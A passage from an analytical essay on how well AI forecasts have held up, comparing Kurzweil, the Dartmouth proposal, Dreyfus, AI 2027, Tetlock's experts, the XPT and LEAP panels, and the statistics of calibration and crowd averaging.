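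The exercise can't identify the good forecasters, because no question had resolved when Carlini published the results. But it suggests that interested, informed people give much too narrow ranges when they make predictions about AI, and there is little reason to assume that a researcher with a strong theory is an exception.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 90% of the time and a critic suspects the true figure is 70%. By the usual statistical convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of failing the forecaster if the claim is true, and an 80% chance if the critic is right. That takes about 20 independent forecasts. A reasonable rule is to fail a forecaster who gets 15 or fewer of the 20 right. This would fail about 4% of forecasters whose true accuracy is 90% and about 76% of those whose true accuracy is 70%, which is close enough to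 the 80% target.

If the true hit rate is 80%, the test needs about 69 forecasts. The number also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A skeptic might assume a lower hit rate and ask the forecaster to prove that it is 90%, which takes about 26 forecasts if the assumed rate is 70% and about 83 if it is 80%.

It is harder still to tell which of two decent forecasters is better. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation in which one forecaster knew the true probability of every event and the others gave the same probabilities with random errors added. Even when the difference in skill was fairly large, 100 questions produced a statistically significant result less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. FutureSearch's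 *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one.

Few people who write about AGI have 20 resolved forecasts, let alone 1,000. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, written by an outsider, graded eight claims from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, so only one had a final verdict.

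Some forecasts never get a score. According to FutureSearch, Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, even though professionals edit them. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an example of such ambiguity. In January its author predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer AI was proving dozens of theorems, and the author assumed the prediction had failed, but then checked the wording and found the case more ambiguous.

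All of these sample sizes assume that the forecasts are independent, so that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Predictions by one person about one technology rarely are. If every pair of forecasts has a correlation of r, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 divided by 6.7, or about 3. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. A thousand of them would still be worth only 3.3. De Garis's handful of due claims is worth even less than its number suggests, since most of them depended on Moore's law or on evolved circuits.

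A record can also look good because of how someone chose it. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will. A journalist who then looks for the best record will find that person, whose eleventh guess is still no better than anyone else's. The same thing happens within a single career, because people rarely go back and count a forecaster's failures. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to talk about.

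A forecaster's record is easier to judge if they publish every prediction in advance and keep the misses on the list. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes predictions that should be checkable within about a year, never edits their wording and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report's own team does the grading and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Readers can see that about half the forecasts came true, whereas most forecasters don't publish enough to work out a hit rate. They can't check the report's calibration, because its forecasts have deadlines but no probabilities.

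### Ray Kurzweil's 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech and text recognition, has one of the longest records of any individual AI forecaster. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86%.

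In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), nine volunteers assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found a success rate of 42%, about half of his own figure. The researchers split the predictions into 172 statements, which each volunteer worked through in a random order, and a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The success rate combines the 27% of the 531 verdicts that were "true" with the 15% that were "weakly true". Another 14% were "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the other 11%. A second group of volunteers on another website rated 57% false or weakly false, but Armstrong and colleagues trust that result less because those assessments weren't randomized or blinded.

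Much of the difference comes from how Kurzweil justified his verdicts. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this "essentially correct" because someone at a desk might have a phone, a camera, a music player and a printer nearby, and new chips with several processors would soon push the number past twelve.

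"Essentially correct" also covers predictions that Kurzweil expected to come true within a year or two. He defends this with the example of a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his vision would still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen. This is a fair point about whether such machines are possible, but a weaker defense for someone who claims to be good at dates. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that many futurists lack a good method for predicting when things will happen, and he cited his 86% as evidence that he has one. When asked for a prediction he got wrong, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

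The outside graders may have marked some of Kurzweil's predictions unfairly. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that readers who misunderstand a prediction will usually grade it false, since most random statements about the future are false. If so, unclear writing lowers a score even when the forecaster had the right idea. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the 42% score because many of the predictions were specific and not at all obvious in 1999.

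How impressive the record is also depends on how sure he was, and he gave no probabilities. The volunteers judged about 48% of his statements true or weakly true, excluding verdicts of "can't classify". If he had given each statement a 50% chance, he would have been almost perfectly calibrated. If he had given each 90%, his average Brier score would have been about 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. His confident tone suggests he meant something closer to 90%, but that is a guess.

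The same book's predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about that year, about half of their verdicts were "false" and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they graded false. All five were about lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing artificial touch, so Kurzweil's one mistake about virtual reality counted against him five times. The statement with the best grade, that the human underclass would still be an issue, was a much safer prediction. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true temporarily in 2020 because of a pandemic.

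Luu gives Kurzweil 7%, using a list of his predictions from Wikipedia instead of the 1999 book. Such a list probably favors striking claims over safe ones, which would help explain the lower score. But three honest graders could report 86%, 42% and 7% for the same man, and a reader who saw only one of those scores couldn't tell how much it depended on the choice of list and the grader's generosity.

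Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in computing deserves more trust than his judgment, because his self-grading shows that he doesn't learn much from feedback. Luu is more critical of the method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and most of the world's gain came from poorer countries catching up.

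One of Kurzweil's worst misses was on life expectancy, a social outcome that depends on much more than computing. In the 2010 essay, he says we can predict the cost and capacity of information technology, but not which company will win a market or when peace will come to the Middle East. So by his own account, the best-documented part of his record, on information technology, doesn't help predict whether there will be a war.

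### The experts at Dartmouth and the philosopher who disagreed

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at two older cases in which the experts did worse than an outsider. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

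Few people could have been better qualified to make this forecast. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. Their plan broke the problem into parts and identified real difficulties, such as the inefficiency of searching through every possibility. They had repeatedly solved hard problems by building simple models and improving them, and they assumed this one would be similar. Computers already did arithmetic that only very able people could do, so they had no obvious reason to expect that understanding a sentence would be harder. It took machines more than half a century to use language well. Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal wildly inaccurate, but also the most reliable-looking estimate available at the time.

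The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He said that AI research repeatedly went through early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and that the optimism of 1965 would fade the same way. He expected this because language is ambiguous, people rely on context, and much of human perception is unconscious. He was right about all of this for decades. But he went too far in suggesting that computers might be close to their limits and that intelligent machines would need something other than digital computers. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and by 2026 they routinely handled ambiguous language.

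Two cases can't show that outsiders are better forecasters than experts. Armstrong and colleagues chose famous predictions, and people remember Dreyfus partly because he was right about so much. Other outsiders wrote about AI in the 1960s, and no one has graded the predictions of those who were forgotten. In a larger sample from the same paper, which covered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012, experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made.

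Neither the Dartmouth group nor Dreyfus gave probabilities, and their wording leaves a grader a lot of freedom. A generous grader could say that the Dartmouth group succeeded, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program there that proved theorems in logic, which was arguably a significant advance. Dreyfus set no deadline for his claim about the limits of digital computers, so the verdict on it depends on the year. The claim looked better in 1975 than in 2014, and it looks even worse now.

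Armstrong and colleagues offer an explanation for the experts' failure. Research on expert judgment in many fields has found that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and badly when a task is unique, involves predicting behavior, or gives late feedback or none. The Dartmouth organizers got quick feedback when they built a circuit or a program, but none on how long it takes to build a mind. Forecasting how whole societies will react to AGI is a unique task that involves predicting behavior, and any feedback will come late.

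### The authors of *AI 2027* grade their scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much easier to grade than anything from Dartmouth because it gives numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo first scored progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, which is different from saying that 65% of its predictions came true. At that pace, an event the scenario places 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. At their later figure of 75%, it would take 16.

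Even a numerical grade depends on how the scores are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the scores within each category of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. A simple average over individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They thought the higher figures were less informative and used the lower ones.

Their clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in software projects. The best score was 72% when they wrote, and they predicted 85% by mid-2025. By their count, the best system reached only 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, credited the same system with 80% and called the forecast remarkably close when another system scored 82% at the end of September. The two assessments probably used different published scores, since companies often report a higher one for a setup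 that lets the model make several attempts. The prediction for August 2025 was only about four months ahead, so being a month or more late was a large error for such a short forecast.

Revenue slightly beat the forecast. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion, and one of the graders later commented on Second Thoughts that the gap had since widened. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas the scenario had companies reaching that level in June. Someone who knew only the coding score would have expected disappointing sales. This is one small case, but it suggests that a forecaster can be wrong about what AI can do and still be roughly right about how much people will pay for it.

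Two other measures show how much the starting point matters. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times when compared with the curve their model should have produced. Progress on how much AI speeds up programmers looked slow mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says in a reply on its blog that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

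Lifland and Kokotajlo were a little generous with the predictions they couldn't measure. In the scenario, coding agents increasingly took instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't find especially large use of agents this way, but they judged the spirit of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently. Kurzweil made the same sort of allowance, though Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge theirs openly.

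Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the miss on the coding test no longer counted. Removing them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but it leaves one of the forecasters' worst errors out of the record of their accuracy. The two headline figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from faster progress and how much from the shorter list.

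Their largest error in the new grading was expecting AI to become much more prominent among the issues that concern the public. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, because AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell this hadn't happened. Two misses are too few to show that they are worse at predicting society than technology. But both were about how people and governments would respond to AI, which is also the most important part of de Garis's story.

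These forecasters compare well with Kurzweil. They published their misses, explained their choices and gave themselves a mediocre grade. They also changed their forecasts in response, while Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that Kurzweil had done so. Unlike most of the forecasters in Todd's scorecard, they had expected too much too soon.

The scenario assigns no probabilities to its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that a specific story can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own forecast was later. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in 2027, but his median for a similar, slightly stronger milestone was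 2030. He now thinks 2030 was a better estimate than the December 2028 their model produced. Grading *AI 2027* therefore tests Kokotajlo's forecast more than Lifland's, although both are named as authors.

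## Comparing one forecaster with groups and simple rules

Someone who predicted every January since 1946 that no world war would begin that year would have been right every time, but that would have taken little skill because world wars are rare. To show skill, a forecaster has to do better on the same questions than a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue", or than the combined forecast of a group.

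De Garis's predictions compare badly with the first rule. The dates have passed for six of the claims in the table. Someone who assumed that none of them would happen on time would have been right about five and partly wrong about the sixth, the spread of public debate by 2014. But this rule is useless for anticipating large changes, and anyone who applied it to AI as a whole would have missed most of what has happened since 2014.

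### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known comparison of experts with simple rules is a study of political forecasting that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 1984 to 2003. He recruited 284 people whose jobs involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them for probabilities on subjects inside and outside their own fields (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). A typical question had three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts, while Tetlock usually cites 28,000. The larger number probably counts the probability of each answer separately.

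Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gave each of the three answers the same probability, a rule that the recent past would continue, and a set of statistical models. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat the chimpanzee, lost to the simple rule and lost by a wide margin to the models. Knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock adds in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts with the highest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

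The best predictor of accuracy was how the experts thought. Tetlock sorted them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes use many ideas, some of them in conflict, and are readier to say "maybe". Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule as well. Hedgehogs were especially poor at long-term forecasts in their own fields. They also learned less when an outcome contradicted them, changing their minds by about 19% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, compared with about 59% for foxes.

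De Garis looks like a hedgehog. His forecast of a world war starts from the number of bits an atom can store, and he once called the war almost certain. This is only a weak reason to trust him less, because the labels describe group averages and a few hedgehogs were occasionally very right.

Foxes tend to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios, which matters for AGI because so many forecasts of it are stories with many steps. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the same question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had pictured it. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100% again, their forecasts were no better than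 the hedgehogs'.

In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's choice of questions made experts look worse than they are when compared with random guessing. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well, and limited the random guesses to sensible options. If the guesses for a growth rate had been drawn from all possible numbers, some would have been as absurd as a million percent. Caplan also points out that the only laypeople in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than both the experts and random guessing.

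Caplan is right that the study doesn't support ignoring experts in favor of the person in the street. But his argument doesn't make the experts look any better compared with the rule that the recent past would continue. That comparison is more useful because anyone can apply the rule. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010), by contrast, thinks the experts' results shouldn't surprise anyone, because expertise means knowing an unusual number of facts about a subject rather than having a reliable way to turn them into predictions.

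Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs on other grounds. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters because they wanted the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He suggests talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then averaging the six forecasts and measuring their spread. A hedgehog who moved toward the consensus would be useless for this. De Garis could be the pessimist on such a panel without anyone having to believe that his war is likely.

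### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of Tetlock's questions covered the next few years, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts for the second half of the century. He also collected a few longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and that particular borders would change or regions secede.

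On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters, who were also well educated. They beat a rule that predicted no change over 10 and 25 years. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just predicting more often that countries would go nuclear.

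Expertise made no difference on the questions about borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a gap well within chance. Both groups beat the base rate, but their errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues don't claim to know why the two subjects differ. The reason may be that a nuclear program takes years and leaves evidence a specialist can interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a secession depends more on what large numbers of people decide. If so, a forecast about two political movements going to war over AI is more like the questions about borders.

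The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries in the sample became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance of showing some skill. The study is good evidence that 25-year political forecasts are sometimes worth something, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

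The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists put it at 11% by 2022 and the others at 18%, so the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. If it had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The people with the best record on rare disasters are often those who gave them the lowest probability, and one disaster can reverse the ranking.

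### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later led a team with Barbara Mellers in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and had about 500 questions. Their team won by a wide margin. Its best forecasters, called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year and across subjects, which is hard to explain by luck. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which matched superforecasters against domain experts on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

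The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some summaries reverse these two numbers.) They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others become more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

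The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the 3rd percentile.

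The typical participant still failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five out of six. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The same would be true of most short-term questions about war.

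Progress in AI surprised both groups. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On that question and three about AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

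The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they may have had real insight into AI, or they may just have been more hopeful about technology. We can't tell which from these questions. There was also no clear link in the XPT between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks.

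### Why an average beats most of the people in it

Combining forecasts has also helped outside the XPT, where the median outperformed individuals. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic experts to predict how well 15 incentives would motivate people to work at a task, and found that combining the forecasts made them much more accurate.

For averages, a little algebra shows why. Call the truth t, one person's guess g, and the average of all the guesses m. That person's error, g − t, is the same as (g − m) + (m − t). Square this and average it over the whole group, and the cross term disappears, because the gaps between the guesses and their own average cancel out. Rearranging gives:

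(m − t)² = average of (g − t)² − average of (g − m)²

Or in words:

Group error = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here means only how far apart the guesses are. It can't be negative, so when errors are squared, the error of the group's average guess can't be larger than the average error of its members.

Suppose the truth is 40 and three people guess 20, 30 and 70. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 900, an average of about 467. The average guess is 40 because their errors cancel out, so the group error is 0 and diversity is also about 467.

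Now suppose the truth is 94 and the guesses are 20, 30 and 40. The average guess is 30, so the group's squared error is 64², or 4,096, which is larger than that of the person who guessed 40. The average individual squared error is 4,163. Pooling removes less than 2% of the error because everyone guessed too low and the guesses were close together.

A dissenter who guessed 90 would have cut this second group's error from 4,096 to 2,401, but would have raised the first group's error from 0 to 156. This is roughly the argument for listening to hedgehogs. Tetlock's results fit it, because the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. Hedgehogs made bigger mistakes than foxes, but in different directions from one another.

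The identity also holds for probabilities scored with the Brier score, which is a squared error. It doesn't hold exactly for medians, which most forecasting surveys report because a few extreme answers barely affect them. If five people put the chance of an artilect war at 2% and de Garis says 95%, the average is 17.5% and the median is 2%. The median is better if de Garis is wrong, and the average is better if he knows something the others don't.

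When forecasters have different evidence, the average of their probabilities is often too close to 50%. If five people each have a separate reason for thinking an event 70% likely, the five reasons together probably justify more than 70%. Tetlock's team in the intelligence tournament did well with a method that pushes the group's forecast away from 50%. A simple version squares the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if all five people got their 70% from the same article, they have only one reason between them, and the adjustment makes the forecast overconfident.

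The 25-year forecasts suggest that this distinction matters in practice. A method that tries to combine different people's information gave the best results over 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better over 25. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people had useful private knowledge about the near future, but that their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise. So for a war late in this century, a sophisticated method probably wouldn't improve much on a simple average.

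### When everyone expects too little

Forecasts of AI since 2025 have often resembled those of the group whose guesses were all too low. In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted that the best AI system would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower. The best system scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Averaging his forecasts with the rest of the panel's would have made them less accurate.

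Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which most readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

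LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons went wrong very quickly. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR's May figure had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. Because the three groups had very different backgrounds, someone could easily have taken their agreement as a sign that they were right. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October that still looked on track.

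Todd says he erred partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% on a test is the same size of step as going from 2% to 4%. Many other forecasters had the same charts and doubts, which probably explains why they made the same mistake. A rule of extending the trend would have done better than most people, but only if it used the recent trend rather than the longer one.

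The leaders of AI companies did much better. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that a reader would have forecast well by assuming that whatever they predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months. Some of their forecasts were much worse. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not it is coming. They would have looked foolish if progress had stalled, and we can't tell from 18 months of faster progress whether they knew it would speed up.

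Their record is also mostly about capabilities. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. So forecasters as a group have been about right on the broad economy so far, but they underestimated how quickly AI would improve, especially in mathematics, where it solved famous problems decades before most researchers expected.

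### A crowd that did better

Not every group underestimated AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. The organizers found most of them through social media and a newsletter about AI. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

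The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended AI research problems, where a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Cybench tests skill at hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks.

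| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

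These ranges are far better calibrated than the ones Carlini's readers gave. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But only about a third of the participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, so the two errors partly canceled. Still, this crowd of mostly junior enthusiasts, which forecast 40% for the end of 2025, was much closer than the more eminent LEAP panel. Most LEAP panelists forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026.

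Survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The survey therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters.

The crowd was less accurate about what happens outside the laboratory. It underestimated revenue by almost half, mostly because sales grew faster than it expected and partly because the organizers had given it an outdated starting figure. It overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar mistake about public opinion in *AI 2027*, but the two errors aren't independent evidence, since their organization helped with the survey and many of its participants probably share their outlook.

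The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge a crowd, but the results fit the pattern that the forecasters predicted test scores better than they predicted what companies and the public would do.

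### What LEAP's 23% means

LEAP is an attempt to find out which kinds of people forecast AI well. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. At the launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. As outcomes become known, the institute will be able to compare the accuracy of individuals and professions.

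Early results suggest that profession matters surprisingly little. The institute made 408 comparisons between expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Economists as a group aren't noticeably more skeptical than people at AI companies, but members of the same profession disagree widely. A journalist who interviews one economist and one computer scientist may therefore hear very different views for reasons unrelated to their professions.

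In the first surveys, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario over a slow and a moderate one as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. The average expert answered 23%. This is the best-known number from those surveys, but the institute first reported it as the chance experts gave the scenario itself, which it had not asked about.

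The 23% is the share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three descriptions, not the probability that the scenario will come true. The closest description may still be wrong in many ways. An expected share of votes also differs from a probability, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will, even though the first expert is certain that most panelists will choose another scenario.

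Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report in November 2025. It made sense to ask the question that way, because no official statistic will show which scenario came closest, so the panel itself has to be the judge. By the time of the correction, though, the earlier wording had spread, and people who repeat that "experts give rapid AI progress a 23% chance" are misstating what the experts forecast.

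LEAP's members can also revise their forecasts, which is an advantage over a prediction in a book. The superforecasters were the more skeptical group in 2025, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, earlier than the experts' median of 2030 and the public's median of 2037.

### The 95 predictions and a mislabeled column

For several years, people who doubted that experts could forecast AI at all cited a much simpler study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, and they often differed by 50 years or more. The paper found that the 62 predictions by experts looked almost identical to the 33 by non-experts.

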